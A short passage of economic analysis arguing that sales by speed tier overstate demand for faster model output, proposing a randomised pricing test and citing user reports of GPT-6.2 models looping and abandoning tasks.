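The share of tokens sold at each speed would be better evidence of demand than the price list, but it could overstate how much customers value speed. A developer can make Fast mode the default for a whole project with one setting, and every request is then billed at the higher price, including many that nobody is waiting for. A fairer test would be to give randomly chosen customers faster output at the same price, measure whether they finish more work, and then see how many keep the service once they have to pay for it.

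Such a test would have to count finished tasks instead of tokens. Some early users of GPT-6.2 told Keverenge's outlet, or posted publicly, that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned jobs too soon, and one coding project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. OpenAI says some reviewers missed substantial changes it made just before the launch. If a model does get stuck in a loop, an Ultrafast user finds out sooner but pays three times as much for each wasted token.
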